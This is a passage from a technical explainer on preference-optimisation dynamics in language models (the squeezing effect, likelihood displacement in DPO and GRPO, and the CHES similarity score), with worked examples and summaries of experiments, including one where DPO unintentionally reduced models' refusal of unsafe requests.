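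|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favourite | 0.70 | +0.70 | 0.80 | −0.30 | 0.60 |
| Second | 0.20 | +0.20 | 0.14 | +0.20 | 0.28 |
| Third | 0.09 | +0.09 | 0.056 | +0.09 | 0.11 |
| Rare | 0.01 | −0.99 | 0.002 | +0.01 | 0.012 |

The second response's logit rises by 0.20 whether training pushes down the rare response or the favourite, but its probability falls in the first case and rises in the second. When training pushes down the rare response, the favourite's logit rises by 0.70, which brings the weighted average of the logit changes up to 0.53, so a rise of 0.20 is below average. When training pushes down the favourite, the average change is −0.16, and every other response becomes more likely.

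In the first case, the favourite gains about 0.103. Only 0.008 of this comes from the rare response, which started with a probability of just 0.010. The other 0.095 comes from the second and third responses, which nobody rejected and which may be better than the favourite.

Ren explains the effect through the softmax denominator. Training can make a response less likely by lowering its logit or by raising the others, which makes the denominator larger. The denominator grows fastest when the largest logit rises, so training mostly raises the logit of the response that is already most likely.

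For a small push, a response $i$ other than the rejected one gains probability only if

$$p_i > \sum_j p_j^2 - p_{\text{rejected}}$$

When a few responses hold most of the probability, the sum of squares is large, so fewer responses gain. The threshold is lower when the rejected response is more likely. In the table, the threshold for the push on the rare response is 0.53, and only the most likely response exceeds it. If the probabilities start flatter, at 0.40, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10, a unit push down on the last response changes them to about 0.46, 0.31, 0.19 and 0.03. The first two responses gain, and the third loses only about 0.01.

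Ren and Sutherland prove that, in a simplified model where only the output layer learns, the rejected response always loses probability and the most likely of the other responses always gains it. They describe the rest as trends. Likely responses tend to gain probability, unlikely ones tend to lose it, and the squeezing tends to be worse when the distribution is peaked or the rejected response is unlikely.

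In this example, a unit push on the second response raises the favourite to 0.88, while the same push on the rare one raises it only to 0.80. This contradicts their other expectation, that the favourite gains more when the rejected response is less likely. The rejected response supplies about 82% of the favourite's gain when it is the second one, 53% when it is the third, and only 8% when it is the rare one. Rejecting an unlikely response does harm because the other responses lose so much probability.

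In *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization*, Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026) reproduced the effect with three classes. They first trained a model to choose class 0, as a stand-in for supervised fine-tuning, and then pushed class 1 down. Class 2 also lost probability, and only class 0 gained. According to their analysis, this can happen quickly because a negative gradient reverses the ordinary training update. Ordinary training closes the gap between prediction and label fastest in the directions where the loss has the highest curvature, so a negative gradient widens the gap fastest in those same directions.

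### Why the author of the rejected response matters

The model uses a separate softmax for each token, where probabilities near 0.70 are common, although a whole response has a probability that high only if it is very short. If every token had the four probabilities in the table, a 200-token sample from the policy would contain about 140 favourite tokens and two rare ones. A response by a person or another model may contain many more tokens that are rare under the policy, because people and other models write differently. Off-policy rejected responses therefore produce more pushes like the first in the table than on-policy ones do, and fewer like the second.

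When the rejected responses are on-policy, the pushes also tend to cancel out. If the rejected tokens come from a distribution $q$, the average unit push changes the logits by $p - q$. For random samples from the policy, $q$ equals $p$ and the average change is zero. In practice, the rejected sample is the worse one in its pair, so $q$ differs from $p$ mainly in quality, which is what training should correct. When another author writes the rejected responses, $q$ also differs from $p$ in vocabulary and style. The average push then raises the logits of tokens the policy produces more often than that author does, whether they are good or bad.

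DPO's weighting doesn't prevent this, because every pair starts with the same weight, however unlikely its rejected response is. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which applies the decomposition to models that read images, attributes the squeezing effect to "easy negatives", rejected responses for which the loss is already small. It argues that DPO's weight often reduces the downward push on these responses too little, and concludes that this unregulated push is at fault, not preference training in general.

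### Adding the chosen response

DPO always pushes the chosen response up when it pushes the rejected one down, and this changes the result of the toy example. Suppose that the third response is chosen, the rare response is rejected, and both pushes have unit size. The downward push adds $p$ to the logits and the upward push subtracts it, so these normalising terms cancel. The chosen response's logit rises by 1, the rejected response's falls by 1, and the other two stay the same. The probabilities become about 0.61, 0.17, 0.21 and 0.003, so the chosen response's probability more than doubles and the most likely response's probability falls.

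If language models worked like this, DPO would reliably raise the probability of the chosen response, but in practice that probability often falls. Ren argues that the two pushes cancel only when they act on the same softmax, which requires the same preceding text. Suppose the chosen response begins "I think" and the rejected one begins "I don't believe". The model draws the word after "I" from the same distribution in both cases, so the pushes combine there as in the toy example. After that word the prefixes differ, and each later token of the rejected response is pushed down in a context where no chosen token is pushed up. The normalising terms then no longer cancel, and squeezing can return. The similarity factor $\mathcal{K}$ spreads the change to other contexts, including those in the chosen response.

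Ren tested this with a simple model that predicts each token from the one before it, using a vocabulary of 16 tokens and random training sequences. When Ren trained the model only to raise the probability of some sequences, its predicted distributions became flatter. When Ren paired these with equally long sequences whose probability was pushed down with equal strength, the distributions became more peaked.

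This shows that concentration can occur even with an upward push of equal strength. It is weaker evidence that squeezing is the only cause, because the sequences to push up and down came from the same random distribution. There was no real preference to learn, and some of the peaks could come from logits drifting apart by chance with nothing to pull them back.

### Measurements in language models

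Ren and Sutherland then tracked training in real models: four Pythia models, with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters, and two Qwen1.5 models, with 0.5 and 1.8 billion. They trained on 5,000 preference pairs from either Anthropic-HH or UltraFeedback. For 500 of these pairs, they measured the log-probability of the chosen response, the rejected response and several responses to the same prompt that were not in the training data. These included rephrasings by ChatGPT, answers to other questions, unrelated English sentences and random strings of words.

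The first experiments used supervised fine-tuning, which has no negative gradient. The chosen response became steadily more likely. Its rephrasings, and even the rejected response, also became more likely at first, as expected if the update spreads to similar text. They became less likely later, when the chosen response had less left to gain and the update raised similar text less. Random strings of words became less likely throughout. The decomposition therefore accounts for changes in responses that the model never trained on, which makes it more credible as an explanation of DPO.

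Off-policy DPO gave a different pattern. Every response in these comparisons became less likely, but at different rates. The rejected response fell faster than its rephrasings, and the chosen response fell more slowly than its own. The rephrasings of the chosen response also fell more slowly than those of the rejected one. These differences fit an upward push on the chosen response and a downward push on the rejected one, each spreading to similar text. The gap between the chosen and rejected responses kept growing, so the training was working by DPO's own standard, even though the chosen response was becoming less likely.

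To find out where the probability went, Ren and Sutherland recorded the most likely token at every position in each chosen response, given the response's preceding words. The average log-probability of the resulting sequence rose from −113 to −63 over eight epochs of DPO. Supervised fine-tuning, which directly pushes up the chosen response, raised that response's log-probability only from −130 to −90.

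The model wouldn't write this sequence as a response, because each token is predicted from the preceding words of the chosen response instead of the earlier tokens in the sequence. Ren and Sutherland also reselected the most likely tokens at each measurement, so the most likely token at a given position may have changed during training. The result therefore shows that the distributions became much more peaked, but not that the tokens that were most likely at the start received all the probability.

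Two further results suggest that the effect extends well beyond the training pairs. Ren repeated the measurement after random strings of words, and the most likely tokens gained probability there too. Ren also trained a model with supervised fine-tuning for ten epochs, then switched to DPO at the same learning rate. After the switch, the probability of random strings of words fell much faster, although the strings resembled neither the chosen nor the rejected responses.

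Ren attributes the decline of the chosen response to many weak effects adding up. Training on its own pair raises its probability directly, but pushing down the rejected response in that pair lowers it somewhat. Pushing down each of the thousands of other rejected responses then lowers it a little more. The effect grows during training because DPO keeps making the rejected responses less likely, and pushing down less likely responses causes more squeezing. A more peaked starting model should also make the decline worse, and Ren and Sutherland did find a larger decline when they fine-tuned the model for longer before DPO.

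The most likely tokens don't necessarily form a good answer. They often belong to common phrases, and when their probability becomes too high, the model can get stuck in a loop. In one of Ren's examples, a model trained with DPO thanks the user for "using me" over and over. In another, an answer about exercise turns into a long series of questions that all begin "What if it makes you". These examples fit the theory, but they don't show how often such loops occur or whether on-policy training would have prevented them.

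Luo and colleagues also tracked the most probable response in two language models, GPT-2 and Pythia-2.8B. With an update rule modified to counteract growth along steep directions, that response no longer gained probability, and the chosen response became more likely. Because the training data stayed the same, this supports the claim that the update itself causes part of the problem.

### Changing the starting probability

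In *3D-Properties*, Yan, Miao and colleagues (2025) varied how likely the responses were before training. The title refers to three problems they find in DPO: the probability of rejected responses drops drastically, training degrades into merely suppressing them, and probability disperses to responses outside the dataset.

Their theoretical argument compares how sensitive the loss is to the two probabilities. The gradient with respect to the rejected response's probability, divided by the gradient with respect to the chosen response's, is

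$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}/\partial \pi^-}{\partial \mathcal{L}/\partial \pi^+} = -\frac{\pi^+}{\pi^-}$$

If the chosen response has a probability of 0.1 and the rejected one 0.001, the loss is 100 times as sensitive to a given change in the rejected response's probability. This is mostly a matter of units, since a change of 0.0001 is a tenth of the rejected response's probability but only a thousandth of the chosen one's. DPO gives the two log-probabilities equal weight, and Yan and colleagues themselves find that the gradients for individual tokens are of similar size. The ratio alone therefore doesn't explain why unlikely rejected responses cause harm. The softmax argument explains the harm better because it includes the update's effect on other responses.

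Yan and colleagues' toy model is a small network with four prompts and ten responses. Four responses are chosen, four are rejected, and two never appear in the training data. A starting probability of 0.12 represents an on-policy response, and 0.02 an off-policy one. When the chosen and rejected responses both started at 0.12, the chosen ones gained probability at first, then lost it as the rejected ones approached zero, while the unseen ones gained. These problems were still relatively mild in this scenario, where the best response reached a probability of about 0.6. Yan and colleagues explain that a rejected response takes longer to become negligible when its starting probability is higher.

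Starting probabilities must sum to one. If all eight responses in the dataset start at 0.12, the two unseen ones start at only 0.02 each, but if all eight start at 0.02, the unseen ones start at 0.42 each. In the second case, the squeezing effect would move probability to the unseen responses because they were already the most likely, so "dispersion" is a misleading name for it.

Yan and colleagues ran the same four combinations with Baichuan2 models of 13 and 33 billion parameters. For the on-policy responses, the 33-billion-parameter model wrote eight answers to each problem in MATH, a set of competition problems, and GPT-4 picked the best and worst. The off-policy chosen responses were MATH's own solutions, and the rejected ones came from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. The table shows the percentage of answers that GPT-4 gave full marks on MATH and on SuperCLUE-Math, a test the models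 had not trained on.

| Chosen response | Rejected response | MATH, 13B | SuperCLUE, 13B | MATH, 33B | SuperCLUE, 33B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No DPO | No DPO | 6.0 | 46.3 | 25.7 | 79.5 |
| Baichuan2 | Baichuan2 | 7.9 | 52.8 | 29.9 | 80.2 |
| Dataset | Baichuan2 | 4.8 | 47.9 | 29.2 | 72.2 |
| Baichuan2 | Qwen | 4.3 | 41.2 | 28.2 | 74.8 |
| Dataset | Qwen | 3.2 | 39.5 | 28.6 | 80.2 |

Comparing rows with the same source of chosen responses isolates the effect of the rejected response. Rejected responses from Baichuan2 gave better results than those from Qwen in seven of the eight comparisons, as the squeezing effect predicts. The exception is the larger model on SuperCLUE with the dataset's solutions as chosen responses, where Qwen's rejected responses gave results eight points higher. Using Baichuan2's own answers as chosen responses also gave better results than using the dataset's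 solutions in six of eight comparisons, which the squeezing effect doesn't directly explain.

These comparisons have some weaknesses. Qwen's answers differed from Baichuan2's in quality as well as probability. The smaller model trained on the larger model's samples, so its data were not strictly on-policy. Before training, these samples had an average log-probability per token of about −0.93 under the smaller model and −0.36 under the larger one.

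The changes in probability are harder to reconcile with Yan and colleagues' account. The next table shows how the average log-probability per token changed during training.

| Chosen response | Rejected response | Chosen, 13B | Rejected, 13B | Chosen, 33B | Rejected, 33B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baichuan2 | Baichuan2 | −0.050 | −0.059 | −0.003 | −0.004 |
| Dataset | Baichuan2 | +0.051 | −0.306 | +0.158 | −0.073 |
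| Baichuan2 | Qwen | +0.068 | −0.174 | +0.002 | −0.313 |
| Dataset | Qwen | +0.085 | −0.116 | +0.057 | −0.078 |

Yan and colleagues report that the probability of the rejected response fell most slowly when both responses were on-policy, and they attribute the better results to this. A high starting probability can't fully explain the slower fall, because in the smaller model the rejected response's probability fell fastest when that response came from Baichuan2 and the chosen one came from the dataset.

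The similarity factor is a more plausible explanation. Two answers from the same model share much of their wording, so the upward and downward pushes largely offset each other. When the answers come from different sources, the model can tell them apart by style alone and quickly lower the probability of one style without learning much about mathematics.

The fully on-policy runs were the only ones in which the chosen response also became less likely, and they gave the best results or tied for them. So a small decline in the chosen response's likelihood is not by itself a sign of failure. Likelihood displacement and the squeezing effect can occur together, but one is not a measure of the other.

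Finally, Yan and colleagues compared DPO with training a reward model on the same pairs. A reward model can lower the score of a rejected response without raising any other score, because its scores don't have to sum to a fixed total. In their experiments, its accuracy also improved more steadily than DPO's. Off-policy pairs may harm a reward model less than they harm a policy, which suggests that the trouble with off-policy data comes partly from the kind of update used to train on it.

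### What the account predicts about on-policy data

The formula for an update has no term for who wrote a response. The author's habits still matter because they affect how likely each token is under the policy and how similar the response is to other text. In this account, the source of the data determines which responses training pushes down, and the learning dynamics then determine how that affects everything else, so the two are not competing causes.

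A response from another source should therefore cause no more squeezing than one the policy wrote itself, if the policy is equally likely to produce either. Ren and Sutherland have some evidence for this. They fine-tuned the policy on the rejected responses before DPO, which made those responses more likely, and the likelihood of other responses then declined more slowly. This fine-tuning should have made no difference if only the source of the responses mattered.

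The source of the responses should also matter less when a loss has no negative gradient, as the replay experiment by Tang and colleagues suggested.

On-policy data should also become less useful as training continues, even if the labels remain correct. A rejected response may be likely when the model generates it, but each update makes it less likely, and after enough passes it is as unlikely as text from another source. This would help explain why Lanchantin and colleagues found that offline DPO performed worse than online DPO, even though the offline responses came from the same starting model.

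On-policy samples should reduce squeezing but not eliminate it. In the four-response example, the policy produces the second response 20% of the time, so it will often appear as the rejected response in on-policy data. Pushing it down raises the probability of the most likely response from 0.70 to 0.88 and lowers that of the third response from 0.09 to 0.06. This speeds up learning if the most likely response is good, but if it is bad, training can't undo the change until the model samples that response and it is labelled as rejected.

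## Why can the preferred response lose probability, even with on-policy data?

The chosen response can lose probability because DPO's loss depends only on the margin between the two responses. With β = 0.1, if training raises the chosen response's log-probability by 14.45 and leaves the rejected response's unchanged, the loss on that pair falls from 0.69 to 0.21. The loss falls by the same amount if the chosen response's log-probability drops by 11.90 and the rejected response's drops by 26.35, because the margin still grows by 14.45. But in this second case, the chosen response becomes about 147,000 times less likely.

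Mouiche and Bahi (2026) measured the average falls of 11.90 and 26.35 in *Gradient-Gated DPO*, after training Pythia-410M with DPO on Anthropic-HH. The log-probability of unrelated responses fell even more, by 27.55 on average, while that of the most likely tokens rose by 5.85.

*Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) defines likelihood displacement over a whole dataset. It occurs when training lowers both the loss and the average log-probability of the chosen responses.

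### Harmless and harmful displacement

When the chosen response loses probability, other responses gain it, and the harm depends on which ones. Suppose a user asks for the capital of France and the chosen response is "The capital is Paris." A shift in probability to "It's Paris" does no harm, but a shift to "It's Lyon" makes the model worse. Razin and colleagues call the first kind of shift benign and the second catastrophic. The average log-probability of the chosen responses can't distinguish the two.

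Displacement is riskier in maths than in open-ended conversation. Razin and colleagues argue that so few responses are correct in maths that almost any displacement moves probability to wrong ones. This is a little too strong, since there are many ways to word a correct solution.

To find the simplest setting in which displacement occurs, they ran DPO on a single, randomly selected prompt with one-token responses. The prompt asked the model whether it agreed with a statement. Before running DPO, they fine-tuned the model on the preferred tokens. The table shows the largest fall in the preferred token's probability during training, averaged over ten runs with different prompts.

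| Model | Chosen | Rejected | Probability of chosen token | Notable tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes | No | 0.96 → 0.27 | Other forms of "Yes" |
| OLMo-1B | No | Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | "Yes", another form of "No" |
| Gemma-2B | Yes | No | 0.99 → 0.77 | Other forms of "Yes" |
| Gemma-2B | No | Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | "yes", "Yeah", other forms of "No" |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes | No | 0.99 → 0.03 | Other forms of "Yes" |
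| Llama-3-8B | Sure | Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | "No", "Never", "Maybe", other forms of "Sure" |

When the preferred and dispreferred tokens had opposite meanings, the probability mostly went to the preferred answer with different capitals or spacing. When they had similar meanings, much of it went to the opposite answer. For example, a model trained to prefer "No" to "Never" became more likely to answer "Yes."

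Displacement can occur without limited model capacity, competition between many training examples, long responses or fine-tuning before DPO. Earlier studies attributed it to these factors, which may make it worse. But it occurred even when an 8-billion-parameter model was trained on one prompt, for which it has ample capacity. It also occurred without the initial fine-tuning and when IPO replaced DPO.

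### How similar responses interfere

Let $g_w$ and $g_l$ be the gradients of the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses. A small DPO step on one pair changes the chosen response's log-probability by

$$\Delta\log\pi(y_w\mid x) \approx \eta\, c\,\big(\|g_w\|^2 - g_w\cdot g_l\big)$$

where η is the learning rate and $c$ is a positive factor, β times the pair's weight. The squared length $\|g_w\|^2$ comes from pushing the chosen response up. The product $g_w\cdot g_l$ measures how much of the downward push on the rejected response spills over to the chosen one.

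If the gradients of the chosen and rejected responses' log-probabilities are orthogonal, their inner product is zero and the chosen response gains probability. If the gradients are identical, they cancel and nothing changes. The chosen response loses probability if the rejected response's gradient points in a similar direction and is sufficiently longer.

In the one-token case, the lost probability can go to other tokens, whether or not they are good answers. A language model represents the text so far as a hidden vector, and a token's logit is the inner product of this hidden vector with the token's own vector. DPO moves the hidden vector in the direction of the chosen token's vector minus the rejected token's. This raises the logit of every token whose vector has a positive inner product with that difference.

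For example, suppose "No" has the vector (1, 0), "Never" has (2, 1) and "Yes" has (−1, 0). The direction of the update is (1, 0) − (2, 1) = (−1, −1).

| Token | Probability before | Logit change | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| No (chosen) | 0.85 | −1 | 0.53 |
| Never (rejected) | 0.05 | −3 | 0.004 |
| Yes | 0.10 | +1 | 0.46 |

DPO has increased the margin, as it is designed to, but most of the lost probability has gone to "Yes." In this example "Never" is a stronger form of "No," so training the model away from "Never" also moves it towards "Yes."

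Actual training also changes the tokens' vectors, which raises the chosen token's probability. Displacement happens only if the change in the hidden vector lowers that probability by more. Razin and colleagues prove that if the hidden vector stays fixed, training on one pair of single tokens can never make the chosen token less likely. They conclude that the squeezing effect, which Ren and Sutherland derived with fixed hidden vectors, cannot fully explain displacement.

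This is correct for a single softmax, but Ren and Sutherland's explanation also relies on longer responses and on other training pairs. The proof doesn't cover those cases, so both mechanisms can contribute.

Razin and colleagues find that training on other pairs can also lower the preferred response's probability. Suppose the chosen token for one prompt is "Sure," and the pair for another prompt prefers "Yes" to "No." If the model already assigns "Yes" a higher probability than "No" on the first prompt, training on the second pair tends to lower the probability of "Sure" on the first. The update for one prompt affects the other even though the two pairs don't contradict each other.

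### The CHES score

A longer response has a hidden vector at every position, so the spillover is a sum over pairs of positions. For position $k$ in the chosen response and $k'$ in the rejected one, the main term is

$$\alpha_{k,k'}\,\big(h_k\cdot h_{k'}\big), \qquad \alpha_{k,k'} = (e_k - p_k)\cdot(e_{k'} - p_{k'})$$

Here $h$ is the hidden vector from which the model predicts the next token, and $e - p$ is the difference between the actual token and the predicted probabilities. The coefficient α is therefore large when the model makes similar prediction errors at the two positions.

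Razin and colleagues found that these coefficients were mostly positive in practice, so they replaced them all with 1. This gives the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score:

$$\text{CHES} = H_w\cdot H_l - \|H_w\|^2$$

where $H_w$ and $H_l$ are the sums of the hidden vectors over the chosen and rejected responses. The formula has the same form as the gradient condition, with the sign reversed, so a higher score predicts a larger fall in the chosen response's probability. Computing it takes one pass through the dataset, without any training.

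Suppose the hidden vectors have only two coordinates, one that is large when the model refuses a request and one that is large when it complies. The chosen response is a five-token refusal with $H_w = (5, 1)$. The table compares two possible rejected responses, each six tokens long.

| Rejected response | $H_l$ | CHES | $H_w - H_l$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly identical refusal | (6, 1.2) | 5.2 | (−1, −0.2) |
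| Compliant answer | (1, 5) | −16 | (4, −4) |

When the rejected response complies, the difference between the sums points strongly towards refusing. When both responses are refusals and nearly identical, their shared features cancel. The small difference that remains points away from refusing because the rejected response is slightly longer.

This effect of length is a weakness of the score. Over 99% of the inner products between hidden vectors were positive for Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback, so each extra token in the rejected response tends to raise the score. A length-normalized version, which uses averages instead of sums, gives the nearly identical refusals a score of 0 and the other pair −0.71, so it still ranks the similar pair as more dangerous.

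To test the original score, Razin and colleagues ranked the pairs in UltraFeedback by it and took five subsets of 512 pairs each, from the lowest scores to the highest. They trained OLMo-1B, Gemma-2B and Llama-3-8B on each subset separately. For all three models, the chosen responses' log-probabilities fell more on subsets with higher scores and rose on the lowest-scoring subset.

Two simpler measures of similarity failed to predict displacement. One was edit distance, which counts the changes needed to turn one text into the other. The other compared only the last hidden vectors of the two responses. Filtering out pairs that merely look alike may therefore leave many of the harmful ones in the data.

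### Teaching a model to refuse

Razin and colleagues then tried to make Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct refuse unsafe requests more often. Both models had already received some safety training. For each model, the researchers built a dataset as follows:

1. They took unsafe prompts from SORRY-Bench, a test of whether models refuse harmful requests.
2. They sampled two responses to each prompt from the model they were about to train.
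3. A judge model labelled each response as a refusal or a non-refusal, and they preferred refusals.
4. If both responses were of the same type, a reward model chose between them.

The data were therefore on-policy at the start of training, but DPO made both models refuse less often. On the training prompts, Gemma's refusal rate fell from 80.5% to 54.8%, and Llama's fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. Both rates fell by similar amounts on held-out prompts.

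For over 70% of the prompts, both sampled responses were refusals. In one case, Llama refused both times to help recruit retired women into a pyramid scheme and offered other help instead, but after training it wrote the recruitment email.

Training only on pairs of two refusals lowered the refusal rate, and so did training only on pairs of two non-refusals. Choosing the preferred response at random in these same-type pairs gave similar results, which suggests that the drop wasn't caused by the reward model preferring weaker refusals. The length-normalized CHES score also tended to rank same-type pairs above pairs with one refusal and one non-refusal.

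This is direct evidence that sampling from the model being trained doesn't prevent harmful displacement. It is weaker evidence about online training, because the researchers collected the responses only once. An online method would have started sampling harmful answers as they became more likely, and the judge could then have marked them as rejected.

When the researchers kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-normalized CHES scores, refusal rates rose instead of falling. They rose more than when the researchers kept all the pairs and added a fine-tuning term to raise the chosen response's probability. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs worked about as well, but refusal rates fell again when the researchers kept more. The table shows the average change in the chosen response's log-probability.

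| Training | Gemma-2B-IT | Llama-3-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, all pairs | −59.2 | −48.1 |
| DPO, filtered by CHES | −45.7 | −27.7 |
| DPO with a fine-tuning term, all pairs | +20.2 | +28.6 |
| DPO, responses from other models | +54.6 | +24.9 |

Training on the filtered data made the models safer even though the chosen responses still became much less likely. Most of the lost probability presumably went to other refusals, so filtering seems to have made this displacement less harmful.

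The last row counts against the view that off-policy data cause the problem. Its responses came from a varied set of other models, and human raters labeled them. On these pairs, the chosen responses gained probability and refusal rates didn't collapse. Razin and colleagues take this as evidence for training on pairs whose responses differ more from each other, although the human labels may also have helped.

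Keeping the chosen response's probability steady doesn't guarantee a good result either. Yuan (2026), in *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, trained Qwen3.5-4B with a length-normalized version of DPO and a fine-tuning term. The implicit reward of chosen responses stayed almost flat, and over 96% of the growth in the margin came from lowering the reward of rejected ones. Accuracy at extracting details from financial filings hardly changed, but accuracy at sorting requests into five categories fell by 30 percentage points. The study had no comparison run without the fine-tuning term, so the cause of the drop is unclear.

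### Lazy displacement in GRPO

GRPO keeps drawing fresh samples, so it is a stricter test of whether fresh samples prevent displacement. Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization*, found that they don't. Correct answers often gained very little probability, and some lost it. They call this lazy likelihood displacement, where "lazy" refers to gains below a small threshold.

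They tested models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters on maths problems. They sampled eight answers to each problem and kept the problems with both correct and incorrect answers. For each of these, they reset the model to its starting parameters, made one GRPO update and measured the average change in the log-probability of the correct answers. Each update used samples from the starting model, so stale data can't explain the results.

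They then repeated the updates without the negative gradient, so that training only worked to raise the probability of correct answers. The correct answers usually gained much more probability than under GRPO, several times as much for many of the worst-affected problems. But for some problems they gained less, so lowering the probability of wrong answers can also help the correct ones. Full training without the negative gradient also scored slightly lower, averaging 39.8% on five maths benchmarks against 41.1% for ordinary GRPO.

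GRPO can strongly reduce the probability of individual wrong answers. If six of the eight answers are correct, each correct answer has an advantage of about +0.58 and each wrong one about −1.73. Each wrong answer is therefore pushed down three times as strongly as each correct one is pushed up, and this ratio grows as the model improves. The same downward push applies to any reasoning that a wrong answer shares with the correct ones.

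In one incorrect response, the model had to count the odd prime numbers below 30. It listed the primes correctly but left out 29 when it picked out the odd ones, so it concluded that there were eight instead of nine. In another, the model found the right answer but wrote it in the wrong format. GRPO gives every token in such a response the same negative advantage, including the tokens in its correct steps.

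Deng and colleagues extend the analysis by Razin and colleagues to groups of answers. They score each token $k'$ in a wrong answer by its total interference with the correct answers:

$$s_{k'} = \sum_{i}\sum_{k} \alpha_{k,k'}\,\big(h_{i,k}\cdot h_{k'}\big)$$

The sums run over the correct answers $i$ and their positions $k$. Unlike CHES, this score keeps the coefficients α. High-scoring tokens often belonged to valid steps. In the prime-number example, they included "odd," "prime" and "intersection." Ren describes them as a harmful group that training should not penalize.

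A group can also contain several correct answers, and training on one can raise the probability of the others. *Token Hidden Reward* (2025) writes the effect as two sums, one over tokens in wrong answers and one over tokens in correct answers. If the correct answers resemble one another more than they resemble the wrong ones, these increases offset some of the interference. A DPO pair has only one chosen response, so it lacks this offset.

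The difference between the two sums also helps identify the problems at risk. Deng and colleagues compared the ten problems with the highest predicted interference with the ten whose correct answers gained the least probability. Five or six problems appeared in both lists, depending on the model, compared with about two expected from a random ranking.

Their remedy, negative token hidden reward (NTHR), reduces the penalty on tokens whose score exceeds a threshold. The threshold comes from how strongly the correct answers influence one another. In the single-update experiments, removing the penalty on these tokens made the correct answers gain more probability than under GRPO. Removing it from the same number of random tokens helped much less, so the benefit depended on which tokens were chosen, not only on weakening the negative gradient.

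The table gives average scores on five maths benchmarks after full training.

| Model and training data | Before training | GRPO | GRPO with NTHR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, MATH | 9.5% | 11.7% | 12.7% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, MATH | 23.1% | 27.0% | 28.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, MATH | 19.1% | 41.1% | 41.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, DeepScaler | 19.1% | 37.8% | 39.6% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, MATH | 31.4% | 33.9% | 36.3% |

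The average improved in all five comparisons, but some of the benchmarks are very small. One more correct answer on AIME24 raises that benchmark's score by 3.3 points and the average by about 0.7. The 3-billion-parameter model's gain came mostly from AMC, and its scores on two other benchmarks fell. The single-update experiments therefore support the mechanism more strongly than the benchmark scores support the remedy.

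### Likelihood against similarity

On-policy sampling can affect the chosen response's probability in two opposite ways. It makes the rejected response more likely under the policy, which reduces squeezing. But two samples from one model may also have more similar hidden vectors than responses from different authors, which would increase interference.

*On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (2025) identifies both factors in a theorem about models that use search tools. A wrong response lowers the probability of correct ones more if the model gives it a low probability, because this increases the coefficients α. The effect is also larger if the wrong response's hidden vectors resemble those of the correct responses.

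A small calculation shows how the factors combine. Suppose the same word appears in both responses after similar but not identical text, and the model considers only one alternative to it. If the word's probability is $p_w$ in the chosen response and $p_l$ in the rejected one, then

$$\alpha = 2(1-p_w)(1-p_l)$$

If both probabilities are 0.9, α is 0.02. If the word's probability in the rejected response is 0.1 instead, α is 0.18, nine times as large. The on-policy pair would then interfere more only if the inner product of its hidden vectors were more than nine times the other pair's.

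The advantage is much smaller for words the model is uncertain about. Raising $p_l$ from 0.1 to 0.5 reduces α by a factor of only 1.8, so a moderate increase in similarity could cancel the benefit. These words also have larger coefficients than words the model is confident about, so they probably account for much of the total interference.

The experiments are consistent with effects in both directions. In the fully on-policy runs of Yan and colleagues, which paired the best and worst of eight answers, the chosen response lost a little probability, with no apparent harm. In the refusal experiment, where most pairs contained two acceptable responses, on-policy data caused a large and harmful fall in the chosen response's probability.

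Sampling more responses can make on-policy pairs more distinct. If a model refuses a request 90% of the time, two independent samples contain one refusal and one harmful answer only 18% of the time. With eight samples, the chance of getting at least one of each rises to 57%. But the model is less likely to produce a harmful answer than a refusal, so choosing the more distinct pair gives up some of the likelihood that on-policy sampling was meant to provide.

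Neither the refusal experiment nor the GRPO experiments show how this trade-off usually works out. The CHES score leaves out the coefficients that depend on likelihood, while Deng and colleagues' score multiplies them by similarity, combining the two effects in one number. A direct test would measure likelihood and similarity separately in on-policy and off-policy pairs, then vary one while holding the other fixed.

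## What happens when a model trains on its own responses round after round?

A model that trains on its own responses changes the data for its next round of training. If one kind of answer becomes more common, the next batch contains more of it and fewer alternatives to compare it with. Many developers also make the trained model the new reference policy, so the penalty for moving away from the reference no longer pulls the model back to where it began. Over many rounds, the model can end up giving almost the same answer every time, or it can keep switching between answers.

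*How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* derives these long-run effects for IPO, whose optimum can be written as a formula, and extends most of them to DPO. The analysis assumes unlimited comparisons and exact training in each round, so neither noisy labels nor poor optimization can explain the results.

### The sampled responses as an opponent

For a single prompt, IPO's optimum after one round is

$$\pi_{\text{new}}(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{w_\mu(y)/\beta}, \qquad w_\mu(y) = \sum_{y'} \mu(y')\,P(y \succ y')$$

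Here $w_\mu(y)$ is the chance that $y$ beats a response drawn from the sampling distribution μ. (The paper's β is the inverse of this one.) A response gains probability if it beats the sampled responses more often than the others do.

Which response ranks first can depend on the mix of responses it is compared against. Suppose response A beats each of B and C 60% of the time, while B beats C 95% of the time. If all three are equally common in the data, A wins 57% of its comparisons and B wins 62%, counting a comparison with an identical response as half a win. B ranks first because it beats C so often, even though it loses to A more often than it wins. If 80% of the samples are A and the rest are split equally between B and C, A wins 52% and B wins 46.5%, so A ranks first.

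The paper proves that no fixed sampling distribution always gives the highest probability to a response that beats every other. But whenever such a response exists, some distribution gives it the highest probability, and the proof uses distributions that favour the better responses. This is an argument for on-policy data, since a good policy tends to produce better responses more often.

DPO ranks the three responses in the same order as IPO in both cases. Its optimum doesn't depend on how responses are sampled when preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, and the paper proves that this is the only such case. In the proof, almost all samples are one of two responses, so DPO fits that pair exactly. If every choice of pair led to the same policy, that policy would fit all the pairs, so the preferences would follow Bradley-Terry. The preferences in the example don't, because Bradley-Terry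 would require a response that beats B 60% of the time to beat C 97% of the time.

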